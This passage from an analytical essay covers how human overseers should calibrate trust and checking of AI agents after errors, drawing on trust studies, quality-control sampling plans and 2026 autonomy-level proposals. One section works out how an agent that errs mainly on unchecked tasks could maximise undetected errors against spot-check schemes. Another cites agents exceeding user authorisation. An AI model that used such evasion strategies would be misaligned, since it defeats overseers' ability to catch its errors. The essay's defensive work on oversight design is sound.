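α/β > w_s(D + w_f) / (w_f(D + w_s))

where D is α + β. With equal weights, the right-hand side is 1, so a failure has the larger effect whenever trust is above 50%. The asymmetry that experimenters observe can therefore appear in someone who is perfectly even-handed.

Unequal weights do lasting damage. If the agent succeeds with probability r, trust eventually settles at

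r × w_s / (r × w_s + (1 − r) × w_f)

which equals r only if the weights are equal. A poor prior matters less as evidence accumulates, but a poor choice of weights doesn't. An overseer who counted every failure twice would end up estimating an error rate of about 2 in 1,000 for an agent whose true rate is 1 in 1,000, however long its record grew.

Guo and Yang fitted the model to 39 people who had worked with simulated drones that looked for threats and were right 70% to 90% of the time. For most people, failures had a larger weight than successes. Chung and Yang (2024), in *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, did the same with 130 people and a detector that was right 62% to 70% of the time. They sorted people into three types: "Bayesian decision makers", whose trust was fairly high and well predicted by the model; "disbelievers", whose trust was constantly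 low; and "oscillators", whose trust swung too much for the model to predict well.

| Type | People | Weight on a success | Weight on a failure | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bayesian decision makers | 91 | 2.21 | 1.88 | 0.85 |
| Disbelievers | 25 | 0.43 | 6.48 | 15 |
| Oscillators | 14 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 1.8 |
| Everyone | 130 | 1.64 | 2.57 | 1.6 |

On average, people counted a failure about 1.6 times as heavily as a success, but all of the extra weight came from the 25 disbelievers. The 91 Bayesian decision makers gave failures slightly less weight than successes. Even so, their trust would have shown the usual pattern of falling more after a failure than it rises after a success. From that group's average starting point, with trust at 64%, a failure lowers trust by 0.33 percentage points and a success raises it by 0.22.

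The disbelievers look biased under any version of the argument. Their fitted trust started at about 18%. At that level, an even-handed person would react more than four times as strongly to a success as to a failure, but the disbelievers reacted about three times as strongly to a failure as to a success. With a detector that was right 66% of the time, their trust would eventually settle at 11%, compared with 70% for the Bayesian group.

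There are two reasons to be careful with these figures. First, Chung and Yang sorted people partly by their average trust, so the disbelievers were bound to get weights that keep trust low. Second, the rating scale ran from "I don't trust the detector at all" to "I absolutely trust the detector", so someone who knew exactly how often the detector was wrong, but thought it deserved no trust, would look like a disbeliever. A large weight on failures may therefore reflect a demanding standard rather than a mistaken belief.

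The disbelievers looked at the images themselves in 78% of trials, compared with 51% for the Bayesian group, but were not significantly better at detecting threats. They also did worse at a tracking task they had to do at the same time, seemingly because of their caution.

It would be useful to know in advance which overseers will react like this. Chung and Yang tried to predict people's types from personality and attitude questionnaires and were right 70% of the time. But 70% of the sample were Bayesian decision makers, so guessing that type for everyone would have done about as well.

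### Why trust recovers slowly

Even if people count each outcome correctly, they may have trouble recognising that an agent has improved. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) suggests that someone who believes an adviser is erratic can accept any number of accurate recommendations without reconsidering, because an erratic adviser is sometimes right. But someone who believes the adviser is accurate has to reconsider after one wild recommendation.

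The explanation came from an experiment in which 89 people estimated the share of blue and orange dots in a display, saw a computer's recommendation, and gave a second estimate. After each trial they learned the true answer. The recommendations were within 1.5 percentage points of the truth at first, then only within 10 points, and finally within 1.5 points again. Love and colleagues measured reliance by how far people moved towards the advice, where 0 means ignoring it and 1 means adopting it. Average reliance was 0.57 at first, 0.32 while the advice was poor, and 0.46 after it improved.

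Practice doesn't fully explain the incomplete recovery. People's first estimates improved, from an average error of 3.06 points to 2.75, so they needed the advice a little less. But their second estimates got worse, from an average error of 1.58 points in the opening phase to 1.79 in the final one. They would have done better by relying on the advice more.

The experiment did not test the proposed explanation, and its numbers count against it. An erratic adviser whose recommendations fall anywhere within 10 points of the truth will be within 1.5 points only 15% of the time, while the accurate adviser always is. Each accurate recommendation is therefore 6.7 times as likely to come from the accurate adviser as from the erratic one. If someone who knew these ranges thought there was only a 1% chance that the adviser had improved, four accurate recommendations in a row would raise that to 95%.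 Participants had to learn the ranges from experience, but they had at least 25 trials in which to regain trust. The explanation works better for pass/fail tasks in which a degraded agent still succeeds 95% of the time, because each success is then weak evidence that the agent has improved.

These people also probably did not overreact to the bad advice. If their own errors were independent of the computer's and roughly followed a bell curve, the most accurate combination would have given the advice a weight of about 0.95 while it was good and 0.3 while it was poor. By that standard, their reliance was about right during the bad phase, but they relied too little on good advice before and after the errors. Some wariness afterwards was reasonable, since they had learned that the adviser could get worse. There was no comparison group whose advice stayed accurate throughout, so we can't tell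 how much of the remaining drop in reliance came from the bad phase.

Trust could also recover slowly because people discount good news about someone who has made a bad impression. Maliqi, Lalot and Quiamzade (2025), in *Of first impressions, shattered trust, and apology*, tested this with 204 employees in Switzerland. Participants watched a job interview in which the candidate was accused of sending sensitive information to her whole department, and either apologised or denied it. They then read that she had helped keep a local volleyball club going.

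People trusted her more if she had apologised, but the good news raised trust by about the same amount in both groups, or if anything slightly more after a denial. The news did not significantly change people's willingness to give her an important task unsupervised. That seems sensible, because dedication to a volleyball club is no evidence that someone handles email carefully. Other experiments have found that people discount news that conflicts with their first impression, and Maliqi and colleagues describe the evidence as mixed.

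### Bad character and poor performance

In the 1980s the psychologists John Skowronski and Donal Carlston argued that whether good or bad behavior carries more weight depends on what people are judging. Honest people rarely steal, but thieves do many honest things, so one theft reveals more about character than one honest act. When people judge ability, one excellent performance reveals more than one poor one, because a strong chess player sometimes plays badly but a weak one almost never beats a grandmaster.

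*Diagnostic value underlies asymmetric updating of impressions* (Mende-Siedlecki, Baron and Todorov, 2013) found that a single principle could explain both patterns. People gave more weight to behaviour they thought was less common, and they thought very immoral acts and very able performances were both uncommon. When an agent does routine work at which almost any competent agent would succeed, failure is the uncommon outcome and should carry more weight, even though the chess example might suggest forgiving errors of ability.

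The principle also supports treating a deliberate breach more seriously than a slip, since an agent that respects its rules should almost never break them on purpose. However, *You are fair, but I expect you to also behave unfairly* reports four studies of moderate traits and behaviour in which people expected a moral person to act out of character more often than an immoral one. A minor lapse is therefore weaker evidence of bad character than a serious breach.

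People can also draw conclusions about the wrong trait. In four experiments with 1,418 people, *‘If Immoral Then Unable’* found that immoral acts lowered a person's perceived ability more than incompetent acts lowered their perceived morality. An overseer who catches an agent breaking a rule on purpose has good reason to doubt that it will follow rules, but not necessarily to doubt that it can do the work.

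### Caution and belief

Distrust may also be a way to avoid large losses. *Psychologie Aktuell's If only we knew how trustworthy we are* describes research by Detlef Fetchenhauer and colleagues on games in which players decide whether to trust a stranger with money. Players consistently underestimate how many strangers are trustworthy. One proposed reason is that misplaced trust costs more than a missed opportunity.

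Unequal losses are a good reason to act cautiously, but they don't change how likely the agent is to fail. Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 5% chance that the agent has degraded, and that missing a degraded agent would do 30 times as much harm as an unnecessary investigation. They should investigate whenever the probability is above 1 in 31, or 3.2%, so 5% is enough. If they recorded the probability as 50% to be safe, the agent would need about 59 extra clean tasks to cancel the exaggeration. A colleague who used the same agent for less important work might also rely on the 50% figure and withdraw it unnecessarily.

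### The hot stove effect

Fetchenhauer and colleagues point to another possible cause of excessive distrust. We find out when someone we trusted lets us down, but we usually never learn that someone we refused to trust would have been reliable. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call the general problem the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove will never sit on a hot one again, but will never sit on a cold one either.

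Suppose an overseer has 1,000 agents, each with a true error rate of 1 in 1,000, and permanently withdraws any agent that makes an error. After 1,000 tasks each, the overseer will have withdrawn about 632 agents, half of those by about task 380. Starting from a uniform prior, the overseer would estimate the error rate of an agent that failed on task 380 at 0.52%, about five times its true rate. If the overseer had kept using that agent for another 5,000 tasks, it would have made about five more errors, and the estimate would have fallen to 0.13%. Because a withdrawn agent produces no new results, the estimate stays at 0.52%.

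The opposite mistake, trusting a degraded agent after a lucky start, doesn't last as long. If the overseer keeps using the agent and checking its results, they will almost certainly see an error within the next 100 tasks.

Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* shows that using a distrusted agent less, instead of dropping it, reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. An agent that gets a tenth of its former work takes ten times as long to complete the error-free run that would restore its estimated reliability.

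Experimental evidence suggests that missing feedback contributes to distrust. In a study described by the Association for Psychological Science, people watched short videos of strangers and decided whether to trust each one in an economic game. Those who learned how every stranger would have behaved became less cynical than those who learned this only for the strangers they had trusted.

The effect may be stronger when people are trying to avoid harm. In *The road not taken*, Vanlooy, Harris and colleagues (2026) had people choose repeatedly between two identical bags of coloured balls, after uneven early draws had made one look better. The mistaken preference did not last when good draws won money and bad ones won nothing, but there were signs that it lasted when bad draws lost money and good ones only avoided a loss. An overseer's position is closer to the version with losses, because an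 error does harm and a success often means only that nothing went wrong. However, the two versions were separate experiments, so comparing them is less reliable than comparing conditions within one experiment.

Missing feedback explains only part of the slow recovery. In *Patterns of choice adaptation in dynamic risky environments*, people chose between options, one of which gradually became better or worse. When they saw only the results of their own choices, they picked the better option 67% of the time after a decline but 44% after an improvement. When they also saw what the other option would have paid, the figures were 64% and 52%. Full feedback roughly halved the gap, but people still responded more slowly to improvement than to decline.

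Simulations in *Conformist social learning leads to self-organised prevention against adverse bias* show that the trap is worst for learners who weight recent results heavily, or who nearly always choose whatever currently looks best. Reacting more slowly helps, but Denrell and March warn that it also makes people more likely to persist with options that really are bad.

An overseer can keep the agent working and check its results before they take effect. This is a better remedy than withdrawing the agent because the checks produce evidence about it, which withdrawal would cut off. The overseer could also give a withdrawn agent copies of real tasks and compare its answers with its replacement's. The comparison is worth paying for only if the agent might be useful again. If an equally good replacement costs no more, the overseer loses little by never finding out that the withdrawal was a mistake.

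The hot stove argument assumes that using an agent reveals its errors. If the overseer stops checking the agent's work, mistaken trust can last as long as mistaken distrust. An overseer therefore needs to keep checking some work from agents they trust as well as from those they don't.

### What an oversight rule should copy

Like people, an oversight rule should react more to an error than to a success when the agent has been reliable. It should also lower its estimate of the error rate slowly after an error, because a few successes are little evidence that errors are rare. But people usually report a single level of trust, while the overseer needs separate estimates of the long-run error rate and the chance of a recent breakdown.

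The rule should count each failure once, not several times as the disbelievers tend to. It also should not discount an error because someone caught it in time, as Yang and colleagues' participants partly did.

Those participants also gave the aid more credit for being right when they had been wrong themselves. A rule could reasonably do the same if the person's mistake suggests that the task was hard, since success on a hard task is better evidence of ability. It should not if the person was just tired or careless.

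The job candidate's apology at least showed that she accepted responsibility, but an AI agent's apology, like the one after the PocketOS deletion, should earn it almost no credit. The overseer should instead give credit for a repair that passes its tests, or for later work that the overseer has checked.

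## How much to tighten checking, and when to relax it

An overseer who keeps an agent at work after an error has to decide which of its tasks to check. Suppose a check costs c, an error that gets through costs L, and a check catches an error with probability d. If the agent's estimated error rate is p, checking a task prevents an expected loss of p × d × L. The check is worth its cost when

p × d × L > c

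which means when p is above c/(d × L). *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) splits expected loss in much the same way, into the probability of a failure, the probability that the failure leads to harm, and the severity of the harm. A check doesn't make failures rarer, but it makes them less likely to lead to harm.

Suppose a check costs $1 and catches 80% of errors. If an error costs $1,000, checking is worthwhile when the error rate is above a threshold of 1/(0.8 × 1,000), or 0.00125. In the running example, with a uniform prior, the estimated error rate is 0.0010 after 999 clean tasks and rises above the threshold to 0.0020 after the error. After m further clean tasks, the estimate is 2/(1,002 + m), which falls back to 0.00125 when m = 598.

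| Loss from an error | Checking pays above an error rate of | Before the error | After the error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $100 | 1.25% | Don't check | Don't check |
| $1,000 | 0.125% | Don't check | Check until 598 more clean tasks |
| $10,000 | 0.0125% | Check | Check |

If a mistake would lose $100, the agent's error doesn't change how much to check. If a mistake would lose $10,000, every task was already worth checking, but the error raises the number of further error-free tasks needed before checking can stop from about 7,000 to about 15,000.

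In the $1,000 case, getting the decision slightly wrong costs little. A $1 check prevented an expected loss of $0.80 just before the error and prevents $1.60 just after it, so an overseer who keeps the tighter checks slightly too long wastes little money. Misjudging the size of the loss matters more, because a tenfold change in either direction determines whether the check is worth $1, regardless of whether the agent has made an error.

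These results assume a fixed error rate. In the earlier model where the agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking down at each task, the error raises the estimated chance of failure on the next task to 2.6%. That is above the threshold even for a $100 loss. The overseer should check about the next 26 tasks and can stop if they are all correct.

The formula also treats each task as a separate decision. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) points out that the classic expected-utility models of when to interrupt a user do not extend to long tasks, where mistakes carry over from one step to the next. If an agent goes wrong at step 5 of 30, the loss includes the wasted work on the remaining 25 steps, so an early step can be worth checking when a later one is not.

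A more serious gap is that the formula ignores the evidence checks provide. In the $1,000 case, an overseer who followed it literally would have stopped checking after 798 clean tasks and might never have learned of the error on the 1,000th. Checking some tasks that fall below the threshold reduces this risk and costs little. For an agent at the standard, each $1 check prevents $0.80 of loss, so checking a tenth of 10,000 tasks costs a net $200. A degraded agent loses $50 per task on average, and spot checks on a tenth of its tasks would catch an error after about 250 tasks. If customers would otherwise complain only after 1,000 tasks, the overseer saves roughly $37,000.

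### Dodge's continuous sampling plan

In 1943 Harold Dodge, a pioneer of statistical quality control, published a rule for moving between full checking and spot checks. Hryniewicz (2011), in *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*, sets out the rule and its many descendants. Dodge designed it for factories, but it works for any stream of tasks:

1. Check every task until i in a row are correct.
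2. Then check only a share f of tasks, chosen without bias. As soon as a check finds an error, return to step 1.

Suppose the agent's error rate is fixed at p, every check is accurate, and someone corrects each error that a check finds. Writing q for 1 − p, a period of full checking lasts on average

(1 − q^i)/(p × q^i)

tasks, and a period of spot checks lasts 1/(f × p) tasks. The share of all tasks that the overseer checks is

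F = f/(f + (1 − f) × q^i)

and errors get through at a rate of p × (1 − F). The table gives the results for i = 100 and f = 0.1.

| True error rate | Share of tasks checked | Rate of errors let through |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 11% | 0.09% |
| 1 in 200 | 15% | 0.42% |
| 1 in 100 | 23% | 0.77% |
| 1 in 50 | 46% | 1.09% |
| 1 in 20 | 95% | 0.25% |

The overseer never has to estimate the error rate, because a good agent quickly moves to spot checks and stays there, while a bad one keeps returning to full checking. Undetected errors are most common with a mediocre agent that fails about 1 task in 50, in which case about 1.1% of tasks go wrong undetected.

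That limit is still 11 times the standard in the example. To keep the worst case to 1 in 1,000 with the same spot checks, the overseer would need a clean run of about 1,100 tasks before each release, and would check 25% of the work of an agent that exactly meets the standard.

Dodge's trigger is the strictest possible: one detected error brings back full checking. This adds little checking because the clean run required for release is short. An agent at the standard goes through about 10,000 tasks under spot checks before one of them finds an error, and then about 105 tasks under full checking. The trigger therefore adds less than one percentage point to the share of tasks checked. The next table keeps the same trigger and agent but lengthens the clean run.

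| Clean run required for release | Average time under full checking | Share of tasks checked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 105 tasks | 11% |
| 1,000 | 1,720 tasks | 23% |
| 5,635 | 280,000 tasks | 97% |

The last row uses the run of clean tasks that Littlewood and Wright's rule would require after an error on the 1,000th task. That rule suits a one-off decision about whether to license a reactor's software, but using it routinely to decide when to end full checking would keep an acceptable agent under full checking almost permanently. A run of 100 clean tasks is much weaker evidence, since an agent that fails 1 task in 100 will still complete such a run 37% of the time. Releasing such an agent by mistake is tolerable under Dodge's plan because the agent will soon make another error, and a spot check may find it.

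The weakness of spot checks is delay. With f = 0.1, each error has a 1 in 10 chance of being checked, so on average nine errors get through before a check finds one, whatever the error rate. Finding one takes about 10,000 tasks for an agent at the standard and 200 for a degraded one. An overseer who finds an error by spot check should assume the unchecked work contains several more.

Dodge chose f, the fraction of tasks checked, based on how soon the overseer needs to notice a sudden deterioration. If the error rate jumps to 1 in 20, the chance that spot checks find nothing in the next N tasks is (1 − 0.05f)^N. With f = 0.1, that chance falls to 5% after about 600 tasks. An overseer who wants the same assurance within 300 tasks has to check about a fifth of the work.

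### Gentler triggers

Hryniewicz calls the one-error trigger the weakest point of Dodge's plan, because a factory that keeps switching between levels of inspection is hard to organise. In 1951 Dodge and Mary Torrey proposed a version in which the inspector continues with spot checks after finding an error, and returns to full checking only if another error turns up within the next k checked items, where k is usually equal to i.

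With k = 100, an agent at the standard returns to full checking about once in 115,000 tasks instead of once in 10,000, but the overall share of tasks checked falls only from 10.9% to 10.1%. The worst rate of errors let through rises from 1.1% to 1.4%, and a degraded agent completes about 400 tasks before the overseer reacts, instead of 200. The stricter trigger is better if tightening only means changing a setting, but the gentler one is worth having if switching is disruptive, for instance because the overseer has to call in extra reviewers.

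Dodge and Torrey also worried that waiting gave too little protection against a sudden breakdown, so they added a third version in which the inspector checks the next four items after an error. This catches an agent that has stopped working altogether. It would not help much in the running example, because an agent that fails 1 task in 20 has an 81% chance of getting all four tasks right.

An overseer can also keep the strict trigger and change the release rule. Under a plan that Belyaev proposed in 1975, an agent that makes an error during full checking has to complete what was left of its current run plus a new run of i tasks. With i = 100, each error adds 100 tasks to the number remaining, and each completed task subtracts one. An agent at the standard finishes in about 111 tasks on average. An agent that fails at least 1 task in 100 adds tasks at least as fast as it completes them, so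 in the long run it stays under full checking permanently. This rule seems better than Dodge's when the overseer can't accept mediocre agents, because it adds almost no checking for good ones.

The US Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989) deals with goods that arrive in batches, or lots. Inspectors take a sample from each lot and reject the lot if the sample contains too many defects. They switch between levels of inspection as follows:

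- from normal to tightened, when they have rejected two lots out of five or fewer in a row;
- from tightened back to normal, when they have accepted five lots in a row;
- from tightened to a complete stop, when they have rejected five lots under tightened inspection.

After a stop, inspection can resume only once the supplier has taken corrective action, and then at the tightened level. Lots that a supplier reworks and resubmits don't count towards any of these totals. Similarly, an overseer shouldn't relax checks on an agent because it has redone tasks it had already failed.

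Suppose the overseer treats every 1,000 tasks as a lot, checks 100 of them, and rejects the lot if any are wrong. An agent at the standard has 9.5% of its lots rejected. After one rejection, it has a 33% chance of another within the next four lots, and that second rejection would tighten inspection. A degraded agent has a 99.4% chance of having its next lot rejected. The rule distinguishes the two agents well but slowly, because each lot takes 1,000 tasks.

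Dodge's plan has no stopping rule, so a persistently unreliable agent stays under full checking indefinitely and the overseer has to do all the work. The military standard instead makes the supplier fix the problem. An earlier edition did this less well because it stopped inspection after any ten consecutive lots under tightened inspection. Brown and Rutemiller (1974), in *Tables for Determining Expected Cost Per Unit under MIL-STD-105D Single Sampling Schemes*, note that any supplier whose goods are less than perfect will eventually meet that condition. In their example, where 4% of items are defective, inspection stops after an average of 661 lots if the permitted level is 4%, and after 34 lots if it is 2.5%.

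By Brown and Rutemiller's figures, a defective item costs $10 to replace if inspectors find it and $30 if it turns up later, and inspecting every item in a lot costs $1.20 per item. They calculate a total cost of $1.36 per item under the military standard and $1.60 with full inspection. With 4% of items defective, inspecting nothing would cost only $1.20 per item (0.04 × $30). Finding a defect early saves $20, so full inspection pays only if more than 6% of items are defective. As long as quality holds steady, the military standard's spot checks cost 16 cents more per item than no inspection. They are worth having only as protection against a sudden deterioration, which Brown and Rutemiller describe as their purpose.

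### An agent that errs only when lightly checked

The 1.1% limit assumes that the agent's error rate doesn't depend on how closely the overseer is checking. Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that the plan still limits the errors let through without any such assumption, although the limit is different. Hryniewicz gives it as

(1 − f)/(1 + i × f)

For i = 100 and f = 0.1, this is 0.9/11, or 9/110, which is 8.2%.

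A simple argument gives the same figure. Suppose the agent makes no errors under full checking, so the overseer releases it after exactly 100 tasks. It then gets every task wrong until a spot check finds an error, which takes ten tasks on average, nine of them unchecked. Each cycle therefore lasts 110 tasks on average and lets nine errors through. The agent can't raise its rate of uncaught errors by erring less often while it is being spot-checked, because nine errors would still get through per cycle and the cycle would be longer. Erring under full checking would only delay its release.

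The limit holds only if the agent can't predict which tasks the overseer will check. If the overseer checked every tenth task, an agent that knew the pattern could get all the others wrong without triggering a return to full checking.

Hryniewicz reports that critics consider the 8.2% figure unrealistic because it assumes the process is controlled by what White called an "evil demon" trying to outsmart the inspector. That objection is fair for a machine that fills bottles, but weaker for a person or an AI system that can tell when someone is checking. Errors can also concentrate in unchecked work to a lesser degree without anyone intending it, for example if the overseer checks everything during quiet periods, when the tasks are easier.

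*Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control* (Derman, Johns and Lieberman, 1959) derives limits on the share of defective items that get through under several modified inspection plans. In one plan, the inspector checks one randomly chosen item in each group of ten, and checks the other nine if that item is defective. An agent trying to get errors past this plan would gain nothing by failing every task, because the overseer would correct the whole group. Its best strategy is to fail about two tasks in each group, which lets 5.3% of tasks through wrong instead of 8.2%. Checking recent unchecked work after an error therefore reduces the errors that get through for little extra effort, provided the work hasn't yet taken effect.

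Meeting the original standard against such an agent would take far more checking. With 10% spot checks, the overseer would need about 9,000 clean tasks before each release to guarantee that no more than 1 task in 1,000 goes wrong undetected. With 50% spot checks, 998 clean tasks would be enough, but the overseer would check 73% of the work of an honest agent that exactly meets the standard. If an investigation suggests that the agent broke a rule deliberately, restricting what it can do will probably be more practical than adjusting the level of checking.

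*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) offers a rule that also works when errors adapt to past checks. Each task gets a confidence score, either from the agent or from a separate verifier. The overseer checks every task that scores below a threshold and spot-checks the rest at random. The aim is to let no more than a chosen fraction of all errors go unchecked.

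The threshold moves only when a check finds an error. Suppose the target is 10% and the overseer spot-checks 5% of the high-scoring tasks. An error found by a spot check then raises the threshold 170 times as far as an error below the threshold lowers it. This is because each error found by a spot check represents about 20 errors among high-scoring tasks, while an error below the threshold shows that the scores are working.

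This guarantee is nearly useless for a very reliable agent, because it only limits the gap between the actual and the target fraction to a constant divided by the number of errors. With a typical step size (0.05), the constant is 40, so the overseer needs 800 errors to guarantee a gap of at most five percentage points. An agent at the standard would take 800,000 tasks to make that many. Gibbs and colleagues also provide a version that limits unchecked errors as a share of all tasks. Its constant is divided by the number of tasks, so 40,000 tasks would bring the possible excess down to 1 in 1,000. Their safety tests used data in which 21% and 30% of the AI responses were unsafe, and they assume that the person checking is always right.

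### Tired reviewers

Human reviewers are often wrong, and they may get worse as the overseer asks them to check more. In Anthropic's experiment, paid testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more other prompts. The automated check performed equally well throughout.

With a $1 check and a $1,000 loss, a reviewer who catches 17% of errors is worth using only if the agent's error rate is above 0.6%, and one who catches 5% only if it is above 2%. The agent in the example has an estimated error rate of 0.2% after its error, so sending more of its work to either reviewer would cost more than it saves. A check that catches 89% of errors would be worth using for this agent, because its threshold is 0.11%. Finding a better check can therefore be a more effective response to an error than using the old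 one more often.

Full checking usually catches more errors in total than partial checking, even when fatigue makes reviewers miss more. Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of the errors in the work they review when reviewing a tenth of it, but only 40% when reviewing all of it. Full checking would then catch 40% of the agent's errors instead of 8%, which is five times as many for ten times the work. A short release rule also limits fatigue, because fully checking 100 tasks tires people less than fully checking several thousand.

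Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that people who oversee AI agents stop paying attention as they approve one routine prompt after another, and over time lose the skill to judge the work. The paper recommends rotating reviewers, training them to recognise fatigue, and giving them ways to keep practising the underlying work. It's a position paper, so its evidence for these remedies comes mainly from research on older kinds of automation.

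Another remedy is to ask people for fewer, more important decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval but only 3% of its requests to run individual commands. This suggests that people read plans more carefully, although they may also reject a safe plan because they prefer a different approach.

An overseer can measure the catch rate by planting known errors in the work. Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, recommend doing this periodically, because few corrections can mean either that the agent is good or that the reviewer has stopped looking. Small tests give only a rough estimate. If a reviewer finds 16 of 20 planted errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be from 58% to 92%. But even 20 planted errors are far more informative than the agent's record, which contains only one error.

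### Why tightening seems to work

Suppose an overseer has 1,000 agents, each with an error rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 tasks. When each agent does 100 tasks, about 95 agents make at least one error, and those 95 average 1.05 errors each. The overseer tightens checking on all 95. Over their next 100 tasks, they average 0.1 errors each, a fall of 90%, although nothing about the agents has changed.

This is regression to the mean. The overseer picked out the agents because of a bad result that was entirely luck here, and luck doesn't carry over. The same improvement would have followed if the overseer had warned the agents, rewritten their instructions or done nothing. If some of the 95 really were worse than others, their results would still improve on average, but by less.

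The effect also works in reverse, when an overseer relaxes checking. An agent released from close checking after 100 clean tasks has just had a perfect run, so its results can only stay the same or get worse. An overseer who compares the two periods will tend to conclude that strict checking makes agents careful and that relaxing it makes them careless. Closer checking also uncovers more errors, which may partly hide the apparent improvement under strict checking.

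The checks are still useful because they stop errors from taking effect. But they have not made the agent more reliable, so it is a mistake to relax or extend them on the assumption that they have.

To find out whether tightening improves an agent's work, the overseer would have to tighten after a random half of errors and compare the two groups. With agents this reliable, the overseer would need about 47,000 tasks in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a halved error rate. A company that runs many copies of an agent could collect that much data, but someone who oversees a single agent could not.

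### Rules for AI agents in 2026

Several 2026 proposals give AI agents levels of autonomy that rise and fall with their record. In most of them, as in the older plans, tightening is automatic and fast, while relaxing is slower and often needs a person. In *The Agentic Company OS* (2026), for example, software may lower an agent's level after a severe regression, but only a human may raise it.

Most of the proposals also set the level separately for each kind of work. A sales agent in *The Agentic Company OS* can qualify leads on its own, while someone else carries out every contract negotiation it drafts. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026) describes agents that repair computer networks and are demoted only for the categories of incident in which their failure rate has passed a threshold. This fits the earlier finding that an error on an unusual task is little evidence of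 how an agent will do on routine ones, unless the same fault affects both.

Each level needs its own record, which may be short. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) gives the example of a team that allows an agent more freedom with routine software updates after a quarter without incident. If the agent made 60 updates in that quarter, the team can be 95% confident only that the agent's error rate is below about 5%. That may be good enough for updates that are easy to test and reverse.

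Weber and Taneja demote an agent when the share of its outputs that people correct passes a threshold, so that ordinary noise doesn't repeatedly demote and promote the agent. If the threshold is 2% of the last 50 outputs, it takes two errors to trigger a demotion. An agent at the standard has about a 0.1% chance of making two or more errors in 50 tasks, and a degraded one has a 72% chance, so the rule behaves much like Dodge and Torrey's.

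Their promotion rule can block very reliable agents. To gain autonomy, an agent must have a correction rate that is low and lower than it was three windows earlier, and a person must approve. An agent that needed no corrections in either window has not improved, so it fails the test. If each window contains 50 outputs, an agent at the standard makes no errors in 95% of windows, so it could usually be promoted only if it had happened to make an error in the earlier window. Dropping the requirement to improve once corrections are rare enough would solve the problem.

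In *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026) tested a rule of this kind on 100 simulated records. The rule combines measures of trust, stability and risk into one score that determines which of six levels of authority an agent can have. If the score falls by more than 0.10 in a single step, the agent drops at once to the level its new score supports. To move up one level, it needs three readings in a row clearly above the boundary.

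When the agent's condition worsened suddenly, the rule restricted it immediately, while a rule that also required three readings before lowering authority took two steps longer. When the same decline was spread over 5 to 20 steps, the faster rule restricted the agent in only 4 of the 100 records. It left the agent with too much authority for 16 to 19 of the 20 steps in the period of decline, compared with about 10 for the slower rule.

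The rule fails because it compares each score only with the one before it, and a slow decline never produces a large enough drop. A CUSUM avoids this problem by adding up small pieces of evidence. A simpler fix would be to lower the agent's authority after several consecutive readings below the boundary, as well as after a sudden drop.

Changes to an agent or its surroundings can also justify tighter checking. *Soei* (2026) proposes rerunning a fixed set of tests on coding agents and automatically demoting them if the results get worse, for example because of a model upgrade. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) argues that an agent's authority can become inappropriate when the conditions around it change, even if the agent does not. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, would give every piece of evidence an expiry date and a list of the components it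 depends on, so that updating a component cancels only the evidence that depends on it. Srivastava says that nobody has yet shown in practice that the method improves decisions, and the same is true of these proposals generally. Weber and Taneja's pilot, for instance, measured the quality of an AI system's answers to 40 to 60 prompts at a time, but did not test whether their rules promote and demote the right agents.

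When Claude Code's automated check blocks an action, the agent normally looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the user has to approve actions manually. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this rule as a backstop against an agent that keeps trying to do something the user would not want.

In a test on 10,000 ordinary actions, the check wrongly blocked 0.4%. If wrong blocks were independent, the chance of three particular actions in a row all being blocked by mistake would be about 1 in 16 million. They are not independent, because an agent that retries a harmless action may meet the same mistaken objection, but three blocks in a row are still good evidence that something needs a person's attention. The limit of 20 blocks, however, does not adjust for the length of the session, so at the same rate an agent that did nothing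 wrong would reach it after about 5,000 actions. A limit on blocks within the last few hundred actions would avoid this.

Dangerous actions that the check allows don't trigger either limit. In a test on 52 real cases where Claude had exceeded the user's authorisation, the check missed 17%, though with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 30%. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. The cost rule supports this advice when the possible loss is large enough, but the testers' results suggest that a review will help only if the reviewer is fresh and reads the change carefully.
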